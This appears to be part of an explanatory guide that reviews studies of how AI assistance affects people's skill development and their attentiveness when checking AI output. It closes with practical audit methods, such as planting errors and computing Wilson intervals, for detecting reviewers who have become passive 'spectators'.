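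Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people's results with AI help can mislead about how well they will do without it. In the study, 124 adults solved logic puzzles alone, then with some of them able to ask for help from a simulated AI that was always right, then alone again. When the researchers predicted performance in the last phase from the middle one, they overestimated the people who had asked for help and underestimated those who hadn't.

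### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers write two short programs with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI users finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference was well within chance. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which test whether people can find out why code fails. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned the library by solving those errors.

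Screen recordings showed several ways of using the assistant:

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
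| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

Full delegation was the fastest approach but not the worst for learning. The people who repeatedly sent their errors to the AI took longest and learned least. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so this ranking is only suggestive. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that typing code out isn't enough to learn from it.

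### Answers, hints and giving up

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two kinds of help for about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chat, and another used a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-prepared hints and withheld the solutions. According to Fan, the ordinary chat raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had never had it. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% but led to no detectable loss or gain on the exam, so the improvement in practice was a poor guide to what students could do alone.

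Adults can also do worse at things they learned long ago. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three experiments with fractions and reading questions. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the correct answers. It disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone:

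| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

The −0.42 figure is for the reading test alone, though summaries sometimes give it for all three experiments together. The first version probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. The second version tested people before the AI appeared, which is fairer, and found less than half the effect.

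People more likely stopped trying than forgot fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the reading experiment, those who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the problems, compared with 1% in the other group, but the difference in skipping was not significant in the second fractions experiment. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, so the effect may be smaller when something depends on the answer. The researchers tested them only immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last until the next day.

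### A trial in which AI helped people learn

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote a second essay, both without AI.

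Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their unaided essays were more relevant and better written. These averages include the roughly one third of the AI group who never used their account, so the benefit for those who did may have been larger.

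Both groups spent about the same time on the task. The group with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching, and enjoyed the work more. But students with the lowest grades gained very little.

Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students with AI were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the gain. In an October revision, they describe the gain after a week as smaller than the immediate one. Cheating on the first test can't easily explain why students still knew more a week later.

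Other experiments have also found gains. Contractor and Reyes compared this result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates ranged widely, and many of the gains came from AI set up as a coach rather than the ordinary chatbot most people use at work.

### What might reconcile the results

The most popular explanation is that the outcome depends on how much of the thinking people do themselves. In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, participants who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial also tended to ask for explanations.

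However, nobody assigned people to think more or less. People who are more curious or determined may both ask for hints and do better later. The groups in the fractions experiment began with similar test scores, which makes a difference in ability less likely but doesn't rule out a difference in motivation. Bastani's trial randomly assigned students hints or answers, but a student can copy a hint without thinking or study a full answer closely. Fan counts three experiments that randomized what the AI offered and none that randomized how much of the thinking the person did.

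The evidence from Contractor and Reyes is also weaker on this point than it first appears. On a test a week later, students who had used AI mainly for explanations were ahead by 0.29 standard deviations, and those who had it write for them by 0.19. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the gap between them is small. Students who had AI write for them produced much better essays while they had it (0.54 standard deviations), but the advantage disappeared a week later.

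Differences in tasks and incentives may also explain some of the disagreement. A student can learn facts about gene editing by reading a good explanation, but people learn programming and mathematics partly by solving problems, which the AI did for them. Contractor and Reyes rewarded students for doing well on the tests, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to finish as fast as they could, which is closer to working conditions in an accounts department at the end of the month. Outside a laboratory, people often use AI to spend less time on a task, and Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that this could cancel the gain they found.

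Most of these trials lasted about an hour. Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, stronger signs were associated with slightly slower growth in skill, about 6% less than average. Programmers who had reached contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. But Yao inferred AI use from these signs, and a programmer can also solve a problem on the first attempt because of skill.

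### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked only at examinations done without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

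The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

The study had no comparison group of centers that carried on without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that doctors hurried because they were busier. The centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

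Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, especially as they still did almost half their examinations without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the result would be more like the skipped problems in the reading experiment than a lost skill, and perhaps easier to reverse.

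Later studies haven't settled the matter. In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI kept improving over three years, particularly among doctors who were already good at it. A letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raises a different concern because examinations without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites another trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

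Experts in other fields have sometimes become better at working without AI after using it. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers then outperformed colleagues who had never had the AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Some may have learned from using the AI, while others relied on it instead of learning. In a call center, people who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster when it was down than they had before they got it.

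### From chatbots to agents

The learners in these trials used chat assistants or simpler tools, and the colonoscopy AI only marked places on a screen. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more, because agents require less participation from the user. Some people in their trial spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and working out what to ask may have taught them something. In the earlier experiment with 54 students, those with an agent understood their code less well than those with a chatbot, which fits this expectation. However, the experiment measured how well they understood one program rather than the skill they gained.

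An agent could also have a milder effect than a chatbot. Someone who hands over the dull parts of a job may have more time for the parts that require judgement, and writing briefs and designing tests are skills too. A trainee will probably learn less if the agent does the tasks he needs to learn, but these trials can't show how much less.

Losing some skills may not matter. Few accountants regret that they can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads, because calculators are reliable and always available. An agent differs from a calculator as long as it makes errors that only a skilled person will notice. The analyst therefore no longer needs to practise typing amounts into a register quickly, but it is still worth her time to practise recognizing suspicious payments.

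### Practising without the agent

There is little evidence that regular work without AI preserves skill, though experts recommended it after the colonoscopy study, The Decoder reports. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they got plenty of practice without AI, while the rate didn't fall for the Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without it. Practice with feedback might do better, because doctors don't find out from an ordinary examination what they missed.

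The analyst can get that feedback by doing one account by hand each month and comparing her result with the agent's. In the earlier example, where a missed error wastes 600 minutes, an account takes an average of 102 minutes with the agent and a review, including time lost to errors, and 120 minutes by hand. Doing one by hand therefore adds about 18 minutes, and briefing the agent to do the same account separately adds another ten. She can then look up each disagreement in the original documents, and will probably find that some of the mistakes are hers.

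Attempting the task before asking for help is a smaller commitment. In the puzzle experiment, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this. This is an association, but Wu and colleagues also varied the price of help at random. When help was cheap, people improved somewhat less than people who had no help, though the evidence for this was weak. The trainee could sort twenty pairs of similar invoices into duplicates and genuine ones before seeing the agent's list.

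### Changing what the AI gives people

Giving hints in place of answers has the best support, because Bastani and colleagues assigned the hints at random. But teachers had prepared those hints, and telling an agent to "only give me hints" may not work as well. Beginners can also need more than questions. In a trial of 329 students that Fan describes, those who received direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work, compared with those who received only prompts to reflect. Commercial assistants now offer learning modes based on similar ideas, but Fan found no test published by mid-2026 of whether any of them improves learning. Users in a hurry can also turn these modes off.

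Simulations would let a trainee make mistakes without real consequences. The company could give him an old month's records with known errors, have him reconcile them alone, and let the AI comment only when he has finished. The closest evidence comes from quite different skills. In a trial with 968 adults, participants practised empathic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. Chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. In both cases the learner did the task and the machine responded, but neither result shows that practising on simulated invoices would prepare someone for real ones.

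The Google DeepMind framework for delegation proposes that AI systems should sometimes give people tasks the systems could do themselves. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* describes this as deliberate inefficiency, meant to keep overseers capable of stepping in. The idea responds to the same problem Bainbridge saw in control rooms. It is only a proposal, and people who know a task is busywork may rush through it.

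The choice of tasks would matter a great deal, because forty routine invoices would give the analyst practice she doesn't need. Pairs like the toner invoices would exercise her judgement, but if the agent handed back only the cases where its confidence was low, she would never see its high-confidence mistakes. It should therefore also hand back a few cases chosen at random, and hide its own answer until she has given hers.

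## Telling whether a person has become a spectator of their own work

Practice without the agent may maintain the analyst's judgement, but that only helps if she uses it on ordinary work. Suppose that by spring she sends the agent the same brief every month, skims its summary and forwards the file to the accounts department under her name. She no longer makes any of the decisions in the file and does nothing that would reveal an error, but the finance manager will still come to her if the company pays a supplier twice.

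### What a spectator does

A spectator is responsible for a piece of work but doesn't direct or evaluate it. Directing means making or changing decisions that affect the result, such as requiring that each payment settle only one invoice. Evaluating means checking the result against something that could prove it wrong, such as a delivery record.

By this definition, someone can be busy and feel involved and still be a spectator. One undergraduate told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long conversation with an AI could be mindless if the student mostly replied "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this".

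Leaving a task unchecked on purpose is different. The analyst may glance at a few of the 400 renamed scans and move on, because a wrong name costs somebody a minute's search. On that task alone, nobody could tell her from a spectator. The difference appears when the stakes rise:

| | Renamed scans | Invoice reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who chooses where to check | Glances at a few names | Opens delivery records and tests the payment rule |
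| A spectator | Glances at a few names | Glances at the totals |

Someone who chooses can also say beforehand what she will leave unchecked, and she doesn't let colleagues believe that she has checked it.

### Consultants who handed over the thinking

Some professionals hand over nearly everything, even on work that calls for judgement. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant received interview notes and business data on three brands of a fictional company and wrote a memo advising its chief executive which one to invest in. The researchers scored the memos on whether they chose the right brand and how persuasive they were. The consultants could all use GPT-4, a model from 2023, however they liked, and the researchers analyzed nearly 5,000 of their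 exchanges with it.

They sorted the consultants by who decided what to do and who decided how to do it:

| Group | Share | Who chose what to do | Who chose how | Quality of the memo | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Consultant | Largely the AI | Persuasive, but less accurate than the centaurs' | Learned to work with AI, but gained little knowledge of the field |
| Centaurs | 14% | Consultant | Consultant | Persuasive and the most accurate | Learned more about the field, but little about AI |
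| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI | Less persuasive, and less accurate than the centaurs' | Gained neither |

Self-automators typically pasted all the data into one or two prompts. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44% of them, or about 12% of all the consultants, handed in the AI's text without changing a word. The others made only superficial edits.

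Self-automators come close to being spectators, but a consultant who submits an unedited memo may have read it carefully and found nothing to change. Candelon and colleagues also warn that someone who argues with the AI at length and then accepts its final version has the same edit rate as someone who accepts the first one. They recommend looking at the whole conversation, though that can't show how carefully a person read.

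The 27% could be too low or too high for an ordinary office. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that Lifshitz, one of the researchers, thinks it may be too low because the participants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. But the company was fictional, so a consultant may reasonably have decided that the memo wasn't worth a careful check, which would make the figure too high.

The effects on skill are less certain than the shares. The evidence for these effects seems to come from the conversations and follow-up interviews rather than from tests before and after the task, and it covers only one task. The consultants also chose how to work, so those who knew more about the subject may have been more likely to become centaurs.

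The cyborgs show that people can be involved in the work without evaluating it. Some asked the AI to check its own answer and were convinced when it confidently defended a wrong one.

### Lapses that people notice only afterwards

Before running their experiment with planted defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, eight of them students. They asked them to recall times when they had accepted AI output without evaluating it carefully, and to say whether they had been aware of doing so.

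Some people already knew they had become spectators of their own work. One paid less attention when rushing, and another stopped checking once the system had done well for a while. A third knew the habit was bad and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

Others found out later. One said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another noticed when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which, they said, "snapped me out of it".

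Several had also stopped watching while the agent worked. One scrolled through YouTube, and another did something else and came back to inspect the result. Inspecting the result matters more than watching the agent, so looking away isn't a bad sign in itself. But the second person described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.

These accounts show that such lapses happen but not how often, because the interviewers asked for examples. They also leave out every lapse that the person never discovered. Somebody who looks for a made-up article will find that it doesn't exist, but nobody may notice that a toner invoice was deleted. In the experiment that followed, people were usually confident about the defects they had missed, so asking team members whether they are paying attention probably won't identify the spectators.

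### How it feels to copy and approve

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports on an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who tested how merely copying AI output affects people's feelings about their work. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task like those in their jobs. Some wrote without AI, some used AI to develop their own ideas, and the rest copied and pasted what the AI produced. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

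After the first task, people who had copied felt almost 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote by hand. Their confidence in their own ability and their sense that the work was meaningful were almost 10% lower. People who used AI to develop their own ideas gave much the same ratings as those who worked without it.

The lower confidence and sense of meaning persisted after the second task. Penn State takes this as a sign that returning to manual work can't easily undo the damage. However, the experiment lasted 20 to 30 minutes, so the effect may have been gone by the next day. The researchers also told people to copy, so the experiment can't show how many would have chosen to.

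At first, copying also raised enjoyment and satisfaction with the result by up to 29%. Once people had to write for themselves, their satisfaction fell to 21% below the manual group's. Someone who is becoming a spectator may therefore feel that their work is going unusually well.

*Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, with 408 people, in which using AI also lowered people's sense of meaning and ownership. The effect was weaker among those who were satisfied with their jobs.

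A person's sense of control is no better as a warning. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people used 15 documents to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation, and most of the participants had help from AI models released in 2026. People with AI covered slightly more of what a good preparation should contain but felt less ownership of it. Average ratings of control were almost the same in all four groups, with or without AI, at 5.04 to 5.12 out of 7. AI may not have reduced people's control, or it may have done so without their noticing.

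Of the 2,992 messages users sent the assistant, only 72 (2.4%) asked it to check, correct, defend or support a claim. Users may have checked claims against the documents themselves, so this doesn't measure how much evaluating they did. But it does suggest that few people think to ask an AI to justify what it has told them.

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues asked people in August 2026 to describe one recent task with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Respondents tended not to feel ownership of work they had only approved. One wrote, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Another barely understood the code an AI had written and expected to be annoyed at having to fix it, "since I don't even feel responsible for it".

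Only 52 people completed this survey. The researchers recruited them through their own networks and social media, and most were heavy users of AI, so their answers are better for suggesting explanations than for estimating how often each one applies.

### Evidence that points the other way

People can let AI make something without becoming spectators. Wei and colleagues asked whether respondents could have done each task without AI, and 42% said "definitely yes" for the task they felt they owned, compared with 63% for the one they didn't. One person had given up writing children's books because they couldn't draw, until AI produced the illustrations they had imagined. Others said bad output helped because rejecting it showed them what they wanted.

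*From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* similarly reports that students kept a sense of ownership when they set the goals, evaluated the AI's output and could explain the final work, all of which count as directing or evaluating.

Owning work beyond one's skills may not go as well with a reconciliation as with an illustration. A writer who can't draw can still see at once that an illustration is wrong, but somebody who can't reconcile accounts is unlikely to notice a wrong balance. Wei and colleagues themselves ask whether the people who own work beyond their skills are mainly those who can judge it, as an art critic judges a painting.

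Many people also feel that AI makes them more able to shape their own lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that this was the most common experience among 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One of them, a flight attendant, credited AI with helping her become a DJ. The researchers collected diaries, interviewed the users and visited their homes and offices between April and June 2025.

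However, feeling more capable didn't make people less tolerant of errors. A business owner kept using her chatbot even though it failed to deliver a promised investor presentation ten hours before the meeting. A medical student noticed a made-up figure in some investment advice only after a long conversation, and laughed it off. Some people also worried about losing abilities, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum.

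Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling capable in the moment may not lead to lasting capacity. Several of them work at Google, which sells a chatbot. They studied people who already used a chatbot daily, so their sample probably left out people who had tried AI and felt worse for it. The study is good evidence that regular users don't have to feel like spectators, but the researchers didn't test whether those users checked the AI's work.

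Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent also interrupt it more often than new users do. A spectator wouldn't interrupt, but nobody knows what share of the agent's errors these users catch.

Directing the work may be no harder than receiving it finished. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one group received a finished AI analysis of the negotiation, and another built the same kind of analysis piece by piece, choosing what to ask about. The second group did about as well and reported slightly less effort (6.17 out of 7, compared with 6.55). Fewer than half of the people assigned to either version finished the study, so those who found it most tiring may have dropped out.

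### What nobody has measured

Nobody seems to have measured what share of people who use agents are spectators. The consultants used a chatbot rather than an agent, and for only one task. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) reports that researchers at Middlesex University surveyed 1,923 people in Canada and the United States, and six in ten said that AI "did most of the thinking". But those people may still have checked the results.

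How people change over months is also unclear. The closest evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which covers pull requests that coding agents submitted to public software projects over 207 days. It reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) examined reviewers' written comments in the same collection for signs that the reviewers were becoming less careful. It describes its results as mixed, with some patterns failing to replicate and others reversing. Even a clear rise in approvals would be hard to interpret, because the agents may have improved or the reviewers may have learned which requests were safe.

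In *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, Wen, Lei and Liu (2026) linked employees' dependence on AI to their later engagement with work. But an engaged employee can still approve a wrong file. A better test of checking would be to plant errors in the same people's ordinary work every month for a year.

### Tests for ordinary work

The analyst or her team can test for the problem without waiting for such a study. The table gives four ways to do it:

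| Test | Worrying result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague plants errors in a file before she reviews it | She catches almost none | Real errors may be harder to find, and she may check more carefully if she suspects a test |
| She explains the result without the agent | She can only repeat its summary | She may understand the method without having checked the result |
| She names a decision that she changed | She can't think of one from the past few months | The agent may have been right every time, or her changes may have been trivial |
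| The team measures how long she takes over each approval | She approves faster than anyone could read | She may leave the screen open while doing something else |

Planting errors is the most direct test, because the team knows what the person should have found. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, tried this with 55 students at Temple University. The students used a tool that suggested code one line at a time, and the researchers had it occasionally suggest a wrong line, such as one that counted down when the program needed to count up.

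Students who accepted more suggestions with a single key press also tended to accept more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this correlation is automatic, since somebody who accepts every suggestion will accept every wrong one. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept somewhat fewer wrong ones, but that correlation (−0.26) is small enough that it could be due to chance.

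Accepting wrong lines was only weakly related to how well the finished program worked (−0.17), perhaps because students corrected some of them later. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably shows whether someone is thinking critically.

The analyst's colleague should plant the errors in a copy and keep a list of them, so that none reaches the accounts department. The team should know that tests happen but not when. The colleague should also count how many correct entries the analyst flags, because someone who flagged every row would catch every error.

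To test whether a person can explain the work, a colleague should ask her about something that isn't in the agent's summary, such as why a particular invoice is still unpaid, and check her answer in case she is bluffing.

Decisions a person makes in the brief or the plan count as involvement, and so do corrections to the result. In November, the analyst could name the one-payment rule as an example. If she has changed nothing by May, the job may just be stable, so she should look for a case that the current rules would get wrong before concluding that she has stopped thinking.

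Approval times are better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A 150-word email takes roughly 40 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves 30 such emails in four minutes spends eight seconds on each and can't have read them all. If she takes an hour, she may have read every one carefully or spent most of that time on something else.

Counting clicks and keystrokes could even make engaged people look like spectators. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. The people who fixed it may have been reading or thinking. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the two groups.

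### What a small audit can settle

Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors and the analyst catches eight. Her measured detection rate is 40%, but 20 errors are too few to say much about her true rate. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result:

(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here d is the share of errors she caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With d at 0.4 and n at 20, the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. Even this wide interval assumes the errors are all equally hard to find, which is rarely true.

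The two ends of that range can lead to opposite decisions in the earlier supplier example, where the agent gets 80% of accounts right and a review takes 20 minutes. A review is never the best choice at a detection rate of 22%, but at 61% it is the best choice whenever a missed error loses about 280 to 970 minutes.

Repeating such a small audit doesn't help much. If she catches 12 of 20 errors in June, the apparent improvement could easily be luck. Her colleague would need to plant nearly 100 errors each time to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 60%. With 40 caught out of 100, the interval narrows to between 31% and 50%.

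A team could plant 100 errors by giving ten to each of ten people, but the result would describe the team as a whole and could hide one member who catches none of them.

A small audit can still identify an extreme case. If she catches none of the 20 errors, her true catch rate is probably below 16%, and she should change how she reviews before December's file goes out. Catching eight would show that she was evaluating the work in that file.
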